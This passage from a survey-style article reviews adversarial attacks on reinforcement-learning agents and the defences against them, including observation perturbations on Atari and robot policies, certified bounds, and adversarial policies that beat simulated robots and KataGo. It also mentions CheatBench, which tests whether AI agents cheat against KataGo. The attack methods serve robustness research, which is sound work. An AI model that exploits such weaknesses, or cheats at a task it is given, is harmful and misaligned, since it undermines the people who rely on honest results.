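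Training still requires finding the worst perturbation at every step. PGD searches for it but may miss it. A convex relaxation instead computes a range certain to contain every output the network could produce within the perturbation budget. This range is usually too wide, so the training also guards against some outputs that no attacker could cause. Under a one-level attack on Road Runner, the agent trained with PGD averaged 20,402 points and the one trained with the relaxation averaged 44,732. Both versions are called SA-DQN, and the results below are for the one trained with the relaxation.

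In their PPO experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents with and without the defence on each robot task and attacked them all. The defended agents did better at the median and at both quartiles, which is direct evidence for premise 2, that the reported policy is typical.

### Costly mistakes and future attacks

SA-DQN tries to protect every choice of action, including choices between two actions that are equally good. Oikarinen and colleagues designed RADIAL to ignore those. It minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and an adversarial loss, which for a DQN is

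$$\sum_y \underbrace{\max\big(0,\, Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\big)}_{\text{cost of the mistake}} \cdot \underbrace{\max\big(0,\, \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \eta\big)}_{\text{room for the mistake}}$$

where a is the action taken and y runs over its rivals. The bars mark the highest and lowest Q-values possible within the budget, and η is a safety margin of half the cost.

Suppose the chosen action is worth 5, a rival is worth 3, and the attacker can move either value by up to 1.5. The rival can reach 4.5 while the chosen action drops to 3.5, so with the margin of 1 the second factor is 2. The first factor is the original gap between the two values, also 2, so the penalty is 4. If the rival were worth 4.9, the attacker could make the policy choose it far more easily, but the penalty would be only about 0.4 because the swap would lose just 0.1 in value.

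Neither penalty accounts for what happens after a mistake. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) proposes ATLA, which alternates between training an attacker against the current policy and training the policy against that attacker. Sun and colleagues later replaced ATLA's attacker with PA-AD to get PA-ATLA. Liang and colleagues object that these methods double the computation and experience needed, and that on Atari the attacker's learning problem may be harder than the policy's.

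Their own method, WocaR, estimates the worst case without training an attacker. Where ordinary Q-learning counts on the best next action, WocaR trains an extra network that assumes the worst one the attacker could force:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{adv}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big]$$

A_adv(s′) is the set of actions the policy would choose under some permitted perturbation of the next state s′. A relaxation gives a slightly larger set, which makes the estimate more pessimistic.

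In the junction example, if the attacker can flip the robot's choice on the bridge, going left has an ordinary value of 10 and a worst-case value of 0, while going right is worth 6 in both cases. WocaR's DQN version gradually raises the weight on the worst-case value to one half. With equal weights, left scores 5 and right scores 6, so the robot learns to avoid the bridge.

Avoiding the bridge helps only if the attacker can't also change the agent's choice at the junction, so WocaR also penalises changes of action. It weights each state by the difference between its best and worst Q-values, which is 10 on the bridge and 4 at the junction. Liang and colleagues took about 18 hours to train each Atari agent with WocaR, compared with 17 for RADIAL and 35 for SA-DQN.

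### Does robustness have to cost clean return?

In the three-state game, the policy that withstands the attacker loses half the clean return. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, extend a 2024 conference paper in which they argue that such cases are rare. Changing a Pong frame by a few grey levels does not move the ball, so the best action is normally the same for the altered picture as for the true one. They restrict B(s) to perturbations that leave the best action unchanged and prove that, in games with finitely many actions, the ordinary optimal policy is then also the optimal robust policy.

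A DQN is not robust, even if the optimal policy it aims at is. Li and colleagues attribute this to how it measures error. Suppose the right action leads by 0.02 in each of 1,000 similar images, and the network's Q-values are exact except in one image, where it overestimates another action's value by 0.05. The average error is only 0.00005 per image, and ordinary play may never reach the bad image, but an attacker searches for it. If every Q-value were instead within 0.01 of the truth on every permitted image, no perturbation could change the action. Li and colleagues therefore minimise a stand-in for the largest error, which they call the Bellman infinity-error, instead of the average error. Their DQN version is CAR-DQN, and a PPO version applies the same idea to action probabilities.

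Li and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues about which perturbations to allow. Li's group argues that the states it excludes make up almost none of a complex task. That seems plausible for a change of one to three grey levels. It is less clear for a robot with a noisy position sensor, because an error within the perturbation budget could hide a wall that calls for a different action.

The theorem also describes what is possible, which existing training methods may not achieve. In Liang and colleagues' tests on Freeway without an attack, the undefended DQN scored 34.0, RADIAL 33.1, WocaR 31.2 and SA-DQN 30.0. On robot tasks, raising WocaR's weight on the worst case increased its return under attack but reduced its return without one.

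### Results on two Atari games

Liang and colleagues ran the most useful common comparison of the first three DQN defences. They measured average returns under ten-step PGD and one-step MinBest attacks, each with a budget of three grey levels.

| Bank Heist | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, undefended | 1,308 | 0 | 119 | 102 |
| SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
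| RADIAL | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
| WocaR | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 |

| Road Runner | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, undefended | 45,527 | 0 | 2,985 | 203 |
| SA-DQN | 44,638 | 20,678 | 4,214 | 5,516 |
| RADIAL | 44,675 | 38,576 | 8,476 | 1,290 |
| WocaR | 44,156 | 38,720 | 10,545 | 8,239 |

All three defences help a great deal against PGD and reduce clean return only slightly. PA-AD does far more damage than PGD. In Bank Heist, RADIAL keeps nearly all of its return under PGD and 43% under PA-AD. In Road Runner, it keeps 86% under PGD and 3% under PA-AD.

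Which defence looks better also depends on the attack. In Road Runner, RADIAL scores almost twice as much as SA-DQN under PGD but less than a quarter as much under PA-AD. WocaR scores higher than both under PA-AD in each game, although it still loses four-fifths of its return in Road Runner.

PA-AD was not always near the worst case either. MinBest reduced the Road Runner SA-DQN agent's return more than PA-AD did, so that agent's worst-case return is at most 4,214.

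### Rerun, copied and downloaded results

Three papers report on overlapping sets of defences in Bank Heist, so readers can follow the same method across papers. The attack is ten-step PGD in every row except the last.

| Defence | Reported by | No attack | 1 grey level | 3 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | Zhang and colleagues | 1,235 | 1,232 | – |
| SA-DQN | Oikarinen and colleagues | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 |
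| SA-DQN | Liang and colleagues | 1,245 | 1,245 | 1,176 |
| RADIAL | Oikarinen and colleagues | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 |
| RADIAL | Liang and colleagues | 1,178 | 1,178 | 1,176 |
| RS-DQN | Fischer and colleagues, by way of Zhang and colleagues | 239 | 191 | – |

Liang and colleagues state that they reproduced RADIAL in their own environment settings, and their RADIAL agent scores 13% less than the original without an attack. Under PGD at three grey levels, WocaR scores 1,214, which ranks it above the reproduced RADIAL agent but well below the original, for which Oikarinen and colleagues reported 1,348. The settings may differ too much for the results to be comparable, or the reproduction may be weaker than the original. Running both RADIAL files in one set-up would show which explanation is right.

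The Bank Heist results probably also contain a clerical error. Liang and colleagues report the same average and standard deviation, 1,176 ± 63, for SA-DQN and RADIAL under this attack, though the two agents differ in every other Bank Heist result.

Later papers could not rerun RS-DQN, an earlier defence that trains a second network to imitate a DQN, because Fischer and colleagues, who introduced it, had released neither code nor models. Zhang and colleagues copied its scores from the original paper and noted that they came from a weaker, four-step PGD attack. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the same scores in a column of ten-step results and left the entries for larger budgets blank. RS-DQN scored so low that the stronger attack would hardly have changed its rank, but the mismatch could have changed the rank of a better defence.

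Zhang and colleagues released their trained agents, which have become an informal policy zoo. Like Tekgul and colleagues, Liang and colleagues appear to have reused released robot policies. They report a clean return of 4,487 ± 61 for the defended Walker policy, SA-PPO, compared with 4,486.6 ± 60.7 in Zhang and colleagues' paper, and they match the RADIAL paper's clean Walker score almost as closely. Two training runs would hardly ever agree so well, so Liang and colleagues probably used the same policy files, unless they copied only the clean scores.

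Researchers also reused the undefended controls. All 24 average returns that Liang and colleagues report for undefended PPO, on four robots with and without attacks, are identical to those in an earlier paper by Sun and colleagues. The two papers share authors. Reuse makes comparison easier, but three papers about SA-PPO on Walker may all contain measurements of the same policy.

Liang and colleagues report an agent of medium performance out of 30 for their own method, WocaR, and for the rivals they trained. This is much safer than reporting the best of 30, but neither readers nor people who download that agent can tell from it how often a WocaR run produces a fragile one.

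### Attacks built for the defence

Testing a defended policy on images perturbed to fool an undefended one measures only whether the attack transfers. The defence could pass this test and still have a weakness that an attacker with the defended policy's weights would find.

The attacker has to at least redo the attack on the defended weights, and even that can fail if the attack depends on something the defence has disturbed. A well-known attack on robots follows the gradient of the victim's critic. Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced the undefended Walker policy's return only from 4,620 to 4,589, while their own Robust Sarsa attack, which trains a new critic, cut it to 914. The policy had seemed almost immune to the first attack because its own critic's gradient was a poor guide for the attacker.

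Learned attackers adapt further because they train against the defended policy. Liang and colleagues trained 100 attackers for each kind of learned attack and kept the lowest return. On Walker, SA-PPO scored 3,668 under MaxDiff but 1,042 under PA-AD, compared with 804 for the undefended policy under PA-AD. Most of the defence's apparent benefit therefore disappeared when the attacker could plan ahead.

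A defence can also overfit to the attacker it trained against. On Hopper, PA-ATLA, which trains against PA-AD, kept 73% of its clean return under PA-AD but 44% under the older SA-RL attack. Testing it only with PA-AD, the attack from its own paper, would not have revealed this gap. Liang and colleagues noticed that the PA-ATLA policy for Walker hops on one leg, and they suspect it overfitted to a specific attacker.

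A fully adaptive attack goes beyond retraining and uses knowledge of how the defence works. For example, a filter might round every pixel to bands of 16 grey levels before the policy sees it. The rounding would remove most of an attack that was computed on the undefended policy and changes pixels by three levels. But if pixel values are spread evenly, six in every 16 are close enough to the edge of a band that a three-level change can push them into the next band, and the filter then turns that into a change of 16 levels. An attacker who knows about the filter will target those pixels and may do more harm than if there were no filter.

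Oikarinen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues that used better-designed attacks to break 13 published defences for image classifiers. Many of the original evaluations had included attacks, but not ones that exposed the defences' weaknesses.

### What RobustBench supplies

RobustBench, the benchmark of defended image classifiers, makes this kind of failure less likely. It fixes the data and the budget for each leaderboard and runs every submitted model through AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning by the user. It restricts defences that would defeat these attacks for superficial reasons, such as by adding randomness or blocking gradients. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the maintainers can record the lower score. Users can also download the defended models in a single format.

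Reinforcement learning has no common leaderboard that retests every defended policy, though it has parts of one, including the released agents and Mohan and colleagues' shared attack library. A leaderboard would be harder to build for policies than for image classifiers. A classifier's answer to one image doesn't affect the next image, so attacks can treat images separately. Attackers that plan across an episode need fresh training and tuning for every policy they attack. A set of one-step attacks would be easy to standardise, but it would have ranked RADIAL far above SA-DQN in Road Runner.

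### Guarantees that hold for any attack

A certificate is a proven lower bound on performance under any attack within the budget, so it removes the need to search for the strongest attack.

The simplest guarantee covers single actions. A program uses the relaxation described above to check whether an attacker could make any other action score higher than the preferred one. Zhang and colleagues report the share of actions that pass this check. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to one grey level, the share for SA-DQN was 100% in Pong and 47.5% in Road Runner. The attacker therefore could not have changed any action in the tested Pong games, so the clean return of 21 is also the worst-case return for those games. A share below 100% gives no such bound on the return. In Bank Heist, where SA-DQN's share was 98.4%, about 16 actions in 1,000 fail the check, and changing just one of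 them can lead to states that the program never checked.

To bound the return itself, a program would have to follow every sequence of actions the attacker might force. Oikarinen and colleagues call the lowest total reward among these sequences the absolute worst-case reward. It is a valid bound if the game and policy are deterministic, but two possible actions at each of 100 decisions give more than 10³⁰ sequences.

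Their alternative, greedy worst-case reward, needs less computation. It follows a single path, taking the action with the lowest Q-value among those the attacker might force. In a test on the opening of Freeway, it usually agreed with the full search, but at two of the five budgets it overestimated the worst-case return in three episodes out of 40. It makes the same error with the robot at the junction, where it takes the right-hand path because 6 is less than 10 and reports a return of 6, although the true worst case is 0.

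A policy with a poor certificate isn't necessarily fragile, because the relaxation may be loose. The undefended A3C agent in Bank Heist kept 99% of its return under PGD at one grey level, yet its greedy worst-case reward was 0.5 points. These two results don't show whether PGD missed a much more damaging attack or the calculation let the attacker force actions that no real perturbation could cause.

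Policy smoothing provides a bound on return without analysing the network's layers. Li and colleagues list Kumar and colleagues (2022) among those who adapted the technique from image classification. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before it acts. Because the noise already blurs the difference between nearby observations, an attacker with a small budget can only slightly change the probability of any outcome. If the agent reaches a return of at least t with probability p when there is noise but no attack, then under attack

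$$P(\text{return} \ge t) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and B is the Euclidean length of all the perturbations in the episode taken together. Suppose an agent scores at least 1,000 in 95% of noisy episodes. An attacker with B equal to σ can reduce this to no less than 74%, and one with twice that budget to no less than 36%. If returns can't be negative, the average return in the first case is at least 740.

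More noise extends the guarantee to a larger perturbation budget but lowers the agent's clean return, because the game is harder to see. The agent must also play many noisy episodes to estimate p, and the bound holds only with the statistical confidence of that estimate.

The budget is the bigger obstacle on Atari. Changing all 28,224 inputs by one grey level produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 0.66, and doing so for 1,000 steps gives a B of about 21. For B to be no larger than σ, the noise would need a standard deviation about 21 times the whole range from black to white. Smoothing certificates can be useful against small or occasional perturbations, but they give no guarantee against the attacks in the tables above.

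### Changes outside the budget

Every defence so far targets changes that are small under some norm. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that this focus is too narrow and that training against such changes can make policies less robust to ordinary changes in the input image.

If a white ball on a black background moves by one pixel, some pixels at its edge change by as much as 255 grey levels, far beyond a budget of one or three levels, but a person would barely notice. Korkmaz therefore measures the size of a change with LPIPS, a score that compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures and roughly tracks human judgement. She looks for changes that keep this distance small and still destroy the return. None of them uses the victim's weights, its training algorithm or the particular frame on the screen.

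She tested brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, shifts, compression artefacts and changes of perspective in five Atari games, and compared them with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's action. The table shows some of the results, where an impact of 1 means the agent lost its whole score.

| Change to the image | Bank Heist: impact | LPIPS distance | Pong: impact | LPIPS distance |
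|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.982 | 0.066 | 0.995 | 0.613 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.219 |
| Blur | 0.979 | 0.167 | 1.000 | 0.035 |
| Rotation (1.4° and 3°) | 0.997 | 0.052 | 0.990 | 0.102 |
| Shift of one or two pixels | 0.985 | 0.049 | 1.000 | 0.246 |

Rotating the Bank Heist screen by 1.4 degrees did as much damage as an attack optimised against the victim policy, and was less visible as measured by LPIPS. An attacker who can only move a camera slightly would not need the network's weights to make this kind of change.

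Some of her changes are stronger than these. She chose the strength separately for each game, and in River Raid the brightness setting multiplies each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracts 275. If the program sets negative values to zero, every pixel below about 115 out of 255 turns black. The LPIPS distance from the original is smaller for this image than for the Carlini–Wagner image, which is a reason to doubt that LPIPS always matches what a person would notice on an Atari screen.

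Korkmaz then compared ordinary policies with robustly trained ones. She reports that the robustly trained policies were more vulnerable to several of these changes. According to Li and colleagues, the affected policies include those of Zhang and colleagues and of Oikarinen and colleagues, whose defences did so well against PGD. Korkmaz presents this as a trade-off that researchers make during training without measuring its downside.

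Defenders can reply that they never promised robustness to other kinds of change. A policy trained to withstand changes of one grey level may do so and still fail when the picture rotates. Oikarinen and colleagues say that their method covers only perturbations bounded by a norm, and they warn that terms such as "certified defense" may "sound very convincing to a non-expert". They also propose extending RADIAL to brightness and contrast by computing the output ranges for those changes instead.

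This reply supports the claims in their tables, but it doesn't address the comparison with ordinary training. If Korkmaz is right, the defence makes the agent more sensitive to a slipped camera than its undefended control, which is worse than merely failing to protect it. Researchers who test only within the budget would then miss failures that the defence had made more likely.

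## Published game-playing agents attacked by an opponent

Rotating the screen changes the image far more than any small perturbation limit allows, but an attacker still has to alter the image directly. An opponent in the same game can change what a policy observes simply by playing. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make a particular victim play badly. It can affect the victim's observations only through actions the game allows, such as moving its own limbs or placing its own stones.

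An observation attack on a Pong agent alters the image the agent receives without changing the game. An adversarial policy acts within the game as the victim's opponent, and its actions, such as lying on the floor or placing a stone, appear accurately in what the victim observes. The rules of the game already limit these actions, so no epsilon applies. But the attacker still needs some other limit, because a stronger player beating a weaker one doesn't count as an attack. Researchers therefore report how much compute the attacker needed compared with the victim, and they check whether it can beat other players.

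### Robots that win by falling over

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) attacked agents for simulated robot contests that Bansal and colleagues had published the year before. Those agents learned by self-play, training against old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360 million steps. Self-play ought to help against attack, since the agent spends all of its training facing opponents trained to beat it.

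As with the learned observation attackers, the frozen victim becomes part of the attacker's environment. If T gives the probabilities of the next state s after both players have acted, the attacker α faces the one-player problem

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

where π_ν is the victim's policy. The attacker does not need the victim's weights to solve this. Gleave and colleagues used PPO from Stable Baselines, with a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They trained five attackers per victim, kept the best and tested it over 1,000 games.

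In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The published blocker wins 47% of games against the published runner. The adversarial blocker wins 86% without ever standing up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. In a penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper doesn't stand up either. Against the median victim, it wins more often than the published goalkeepers do.

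In sumo wrestling, a player who falls loses immediately, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three published wrestlers fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the attackers won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best published opponents did. The three wrestlers were trained with the same recipe but different seeds, so someone who downloaded only one could have reached quite different conclusions about the recipe depending on which one they chose. Some of the variation may come from the attackers, since each wrestler faced a different one.

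Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unusual behavior would defeat the victims by running them against an opponent that moves at random and one that doesn't move at all. These opponents won 30% to 50% of the penalty shoot-outs but less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so in those two games, at least, an opponent has to behave unusually in a particular way to beat the victims.

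### Hiding the opponent from the victim

The blocker might also win by getting in the way. To separate this from the effect of the victim seeing the blocker, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the victim. They replaced the blocker's position in the victim's observation with a fixed value from a typical start of the game, and left the victim's policy and the blocker unchanged.

| Blocker in You Shall Not Pass | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
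|---|---|---|
| Published | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The runner does much worse against the published blocker when it can't see its opponent, as expected. But against the adversarial blocker, hiding the opponent takes the runner from nearly always losing to nearly always winning. The attacker's body was in the same place whether or not the runner could see it, so the damage must come through the runner's observation. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, although the zoo holds only one runner for this game. The trend in the other games was similar but less clear.

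Gleave and colleagues also suspected that victims are easier to attack when the opponent controls more of their inputs. The attack worked much less well in sumo between four-legged robots, where the opponent's joints account for 15 inputs, than between humanoids, where they account for 24. But four-legged robots are presumably also harder to topple, which could explain some or all of the difference.

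### Fine-tuning the victim, then attacking again

One defence is to fine-tune the victim against its attacker. In You Shall Not Pass, this cut the adversarial blocker's win rate to around 10%. A runner fine-tuned against the attacker alone could no longer play well against the normal blocker. A runner fine-tuned against both did better, but still lost 57% of its games against the normal blocker, about nine percentage points more than before fine-tuning.

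Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the fine-tuned runners. These attackers won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. They used a different method, lying on the ground where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because the defence had apparently removed the attack that confused the runner, leaving one that relied on physical contact. They proposed repeating the process with a growing pool of attackers.

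These robots were not especially good at their games, so a more capable victim might not have such weaknesses. The natural next step was to attack an agent far better than any human.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source program by David Wu that plays the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores the moves that look promising. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. A result against KataGo is therefore incomplete unless it gives both the victim's network and its number of visits.

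Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, allowed their attacker to run KataGo's network on any position but not to read its weights. They trained it as follows:

1. The attacker starts as a random network and plays against an early KataGo network that uses no search.
2. It plans its own moves by tree search, with KataGo's network supplying KataGo's replies.
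3. It learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit the victim and not to imitate it.
4. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a later KataGo network, and finally to one that searches more.

KataGo's developers publish its whole training history, so an adversary can train against progressively stronger versions of the program. An adversary that began with random play against the finished program would lose every game and have little to learn from.

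Training the first attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which played without search. It tricked the network into passing too early, which ended the game while some of the attacker's stones still stood in KataGo's territory and kept that territory from counting. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, so the trick depends on the computer scoring rules, though KataGo was trained for those rules. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it could not pass until its territory was secure, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

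They then repeated the attack on the patched victim. The new "cyclic" attacker leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won all 1,048 games against the patched network playing without search. Against the unpatched network, it won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, enough search to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It still won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, where a move takes over an hour on a good home computer. The last two figures come from 50 games each, too few to be sure that the extra search helped KataGo.

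For most of a game against the cyclic attacker, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but human amateurs easily beat the attacker, so its wins can't come from general skill.

A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones. For comparison, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone advantage, and said he could not be confident of doing it again. The versions and settings were different, but the contrast suggests that a program's ordinary strength is a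 poor guide to its weakest point.

### The defended networks and the next attacks

From mid-December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of its 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different version of the cyclic attack.

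Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued against networks with more of this training. They also proposed a measure that does some of the work of epsilon. For a victim π, it is the least computing that anyone needs to train an attacker α that wins often enough:

$$C_p(\pi) = \min\{\text{cost of training } \alpha : P(\alpha \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1 - p\}$$

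The attacker must not use more computing per move than the victim. A copy of the victim would win half its games, so with p at 50% the measure cannot exceed the computing used to train the victim. Any successful attack also gives an upper bound, as it does for worst-case return.

The table shows both papers' results against the official KataGo networks. The attackers used 600 visits in every case, and the last column gives their training compute as a share of the victim's.

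| Victim network | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022, undefended | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
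| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo gives up two stones, apparently to take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

The table does not show that KataGo became more fragile between May 2023 and May 2024, because each defended network faced a different attacker and the later attackers may have been better. Compute estimates also differ between papers. Wang and colleagues put the first cyclic attacker at 14% of its victim's training compute, while Tseng and colleagues put the same attacker at 10% because their estimate of the victim's compute was higher.

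The listed figures also include the compute used to train any earlier attackers that an attacker was built on. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days in total, but 3,378 of those went into the attacker it started from. The remaining 293 GPU-days were about 0.7% of the compute used to train the victim. Releasing an attacker publicly reduces the compute needed for the next attack, as releasing a victim does.

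### More rounds, and a different network

KataGo's developers mostly want a strong Go program and can devote only a small share of training to rare positions. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried more intensive adversarial training on the June 2022 network. They trained the victim against the latest attacker, trained a new attacker against the updated victim, and repeated this nine times. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

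Each victim learned to beat the attackers it had already faced, usually in more than 95% of games once it used some search. The final victim still lost to a final attacker trained against it, in 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. It had also become a worse Go player, losing 66% of games to the network it had started from when both used the same amount of search.

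Tseng and colleagues separately trained another attacker, which beat the final victim in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Anyone who had tested with this attacker alone would have reported that moderate search solves the problem. But a different attacker achieved the 59% result against the same frozen victim, also at 4,096 visits, so the defence had worked against only one of the two.

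Wu had suggested that the weakness comes from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and may never learn to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With heavy search, the program reached roughly the level of top professionals, but a cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. This is good evidence that convolution alone does not explain the weakness, especially as the original attacker, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. It is poor evidence that the new design can be exploited with little compute, because training the attacker took more than four times as much compute in total as training the victim.

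*ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that combines the two designs and reports that it greatly reduces the published cyclic attacker's success rate, which had averaged 70%. KataGo's own defended networks also held up against that attacker, but they later lost to attackers trained against them.

In the robot contests, the second attack differed from the first, which gave some hope that each round of defence would remove one kind of weakness. In Go, however, most successful attacks on defended victims repeated the same trick with a ring of a different size or a different group inside it. A human who understands one of these rings can handle them all by capturing the group inside before the ring is captured, but the networks did not learn this from thousands of GPU-days of training on examples.

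### What a named, maintained victim made possible

All of this depended on everyone having access to the same victim. Anyone can download each official network in the table by its full name, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, provides the games. Wu independently confirmed both of the first attacks. Other Go players learned the cyclic attack and used it against KataGo and four other programs. Wang and colleagues also put their attacker on a public Go server for a month, where novices could check that it plays badly.

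Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time. Their attacker won 90% of games against a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, when the copy played without search. The copy was proprietary, so outsiders could not rerun the attack on the same victim or release a repaired version.

KataGo's developer also responded to the attacks, changing the training within weeks of the first ones becoming public and releasing the results. In February 2024 he added positions from the newer attacks. The attackers could then test his defence instead of their own, which removes the suspicion that they had chosen a weak one. The Pong agent in RL Baselines3 Zoo has no later version retrained to resist attacks.

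Attack results against a maintained agent go out of date as the agent is updated. By mid-2026, KataGo's training site listed 944 networks, and the strongest had arrived that April, almost two years after the last one in the table. AI Sensei, a Go-analysis service, reports that KataGo has since moved to a transformer design. The earlier transformer's defeat is a reason to expect that the new networks are vulnerable too, and Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still lists circular groups among the weaknesses of Go programs. But neither provides a win rate against the new networks, and the old percentages can't be assumed to apply to them.

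A study can avoid confusion by stating which version it uses. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat when playing against KataGo, specifies version 1.18.2 of the program and one particular network.

### One game, and a victim that does not learn

This work covers only one family of agents in one game, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Without retraining, their attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Human players did far better against these programs with the same strategy, so the weakness itself is widespread. But the programs all learn by self-play in much the same way, so their shared weakness provides little evidence about a DQN playing Breakout.

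One superhuman agent that loses to a bad player is enough to refute the idea that great average skill guarantees robustness, and another hundred games would add little. Three defences in Go and a small experiment with robots only weakly support the much broader claim that defences in general fail against new attackers.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses a related attack on models that predict the next move of a board game. The attacker plays only legal moves, and one version picks the move most likely to make the model answer with an illegal one. These results can't be added to the win rates above, because making an illegal move is a different failure from losing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents another related method, MADRID, which searches for game situations that a policy handles badly and needs no training of its own. Searches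 of this kind that need less computing could help defenders, because the attackers took 18 times as much computing as the defence in the nine rounds of Go training.

The other objection is that all of these attackers trained against a victim with frozen weights, which could not learn from its defeats, while a person who fell for the same trick a hundred times would presumably notice. In support of this objection, KataGo became nearly immune to the first cyclic attacker within five months. Gleave and colleagues reply that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a policy and then freeze it, so that later training can't introduce new faults. Anyone who runs a downloaded network is also using frozen weights, and the attacks apply to that network for as long as people use it.

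The question is still open for an agent that keeps learning during play. Even in the nine-round experiment, victim and attacker took turns, and each trained against a frozen copy of the other. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the victim while an attacker is still probing it, but they leave this to future work. Finding attacks takes a lot of computation, which may favour such a defender. But if a policy changes after every game, other laboratories can no longer download and check it.

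## Robustness scores and the baselines they are divided by

A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so researchers can compare attacks by their win rates. Most other shared policies earn points, and 20 points is nearly a perfect score in Pong but almost nothing in Seaquest. To compare damage across games or agents, researchers usually divide a policy's return under attack by its return without an attack, called the clean return. Premise 4 is that the score measures the harm done and not the policy's initial quality. Dividing by the clean return could make that premise false, because the clean return is a measure of initial quality.

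### Four measures of damage

Let R(ε) be a policy's average return under an attack with budget ε, so that R(0) is its clean return. The simplest measure is the attacked return R(ε) itself, and the retained fraction is R(ε)/R(0). The two can rank agents in opposite orders, as in this made-up example:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean return | 1,000 | 400 |
| Attacked return | 500 | 300 |
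| Points lost | 500 | 100 |
| Retained fraction | 50% | 75% |

A is the better agent to deploy against this attacker because it still scores 200 points more than B. B keeps a larger fraction of its baseline score, but that baseline was lower.

The retained fraction treats zero as the score of an agent with no skill. In many games, random button-pressing earns something, and a fairer fraction counts only the points above that:

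$$\frac{R(\epsilon) - R_{\text{rand}}}{R(0) - R_{\text{rand}}}$$

where R_rand is the average return of random play. If random play scores 250, A and B both keep exactly a third of their margin. If it scores less, B keeps the larger share, and if it scores more, A does. The order depends on a property of the game that readers can't work out from either agent's results.

The area under the return–epsilon curve, or AUC-ε, combines several budgets in one number. Mohan and colleagues divide this area by the area there would be if the return stayed at its clean level:

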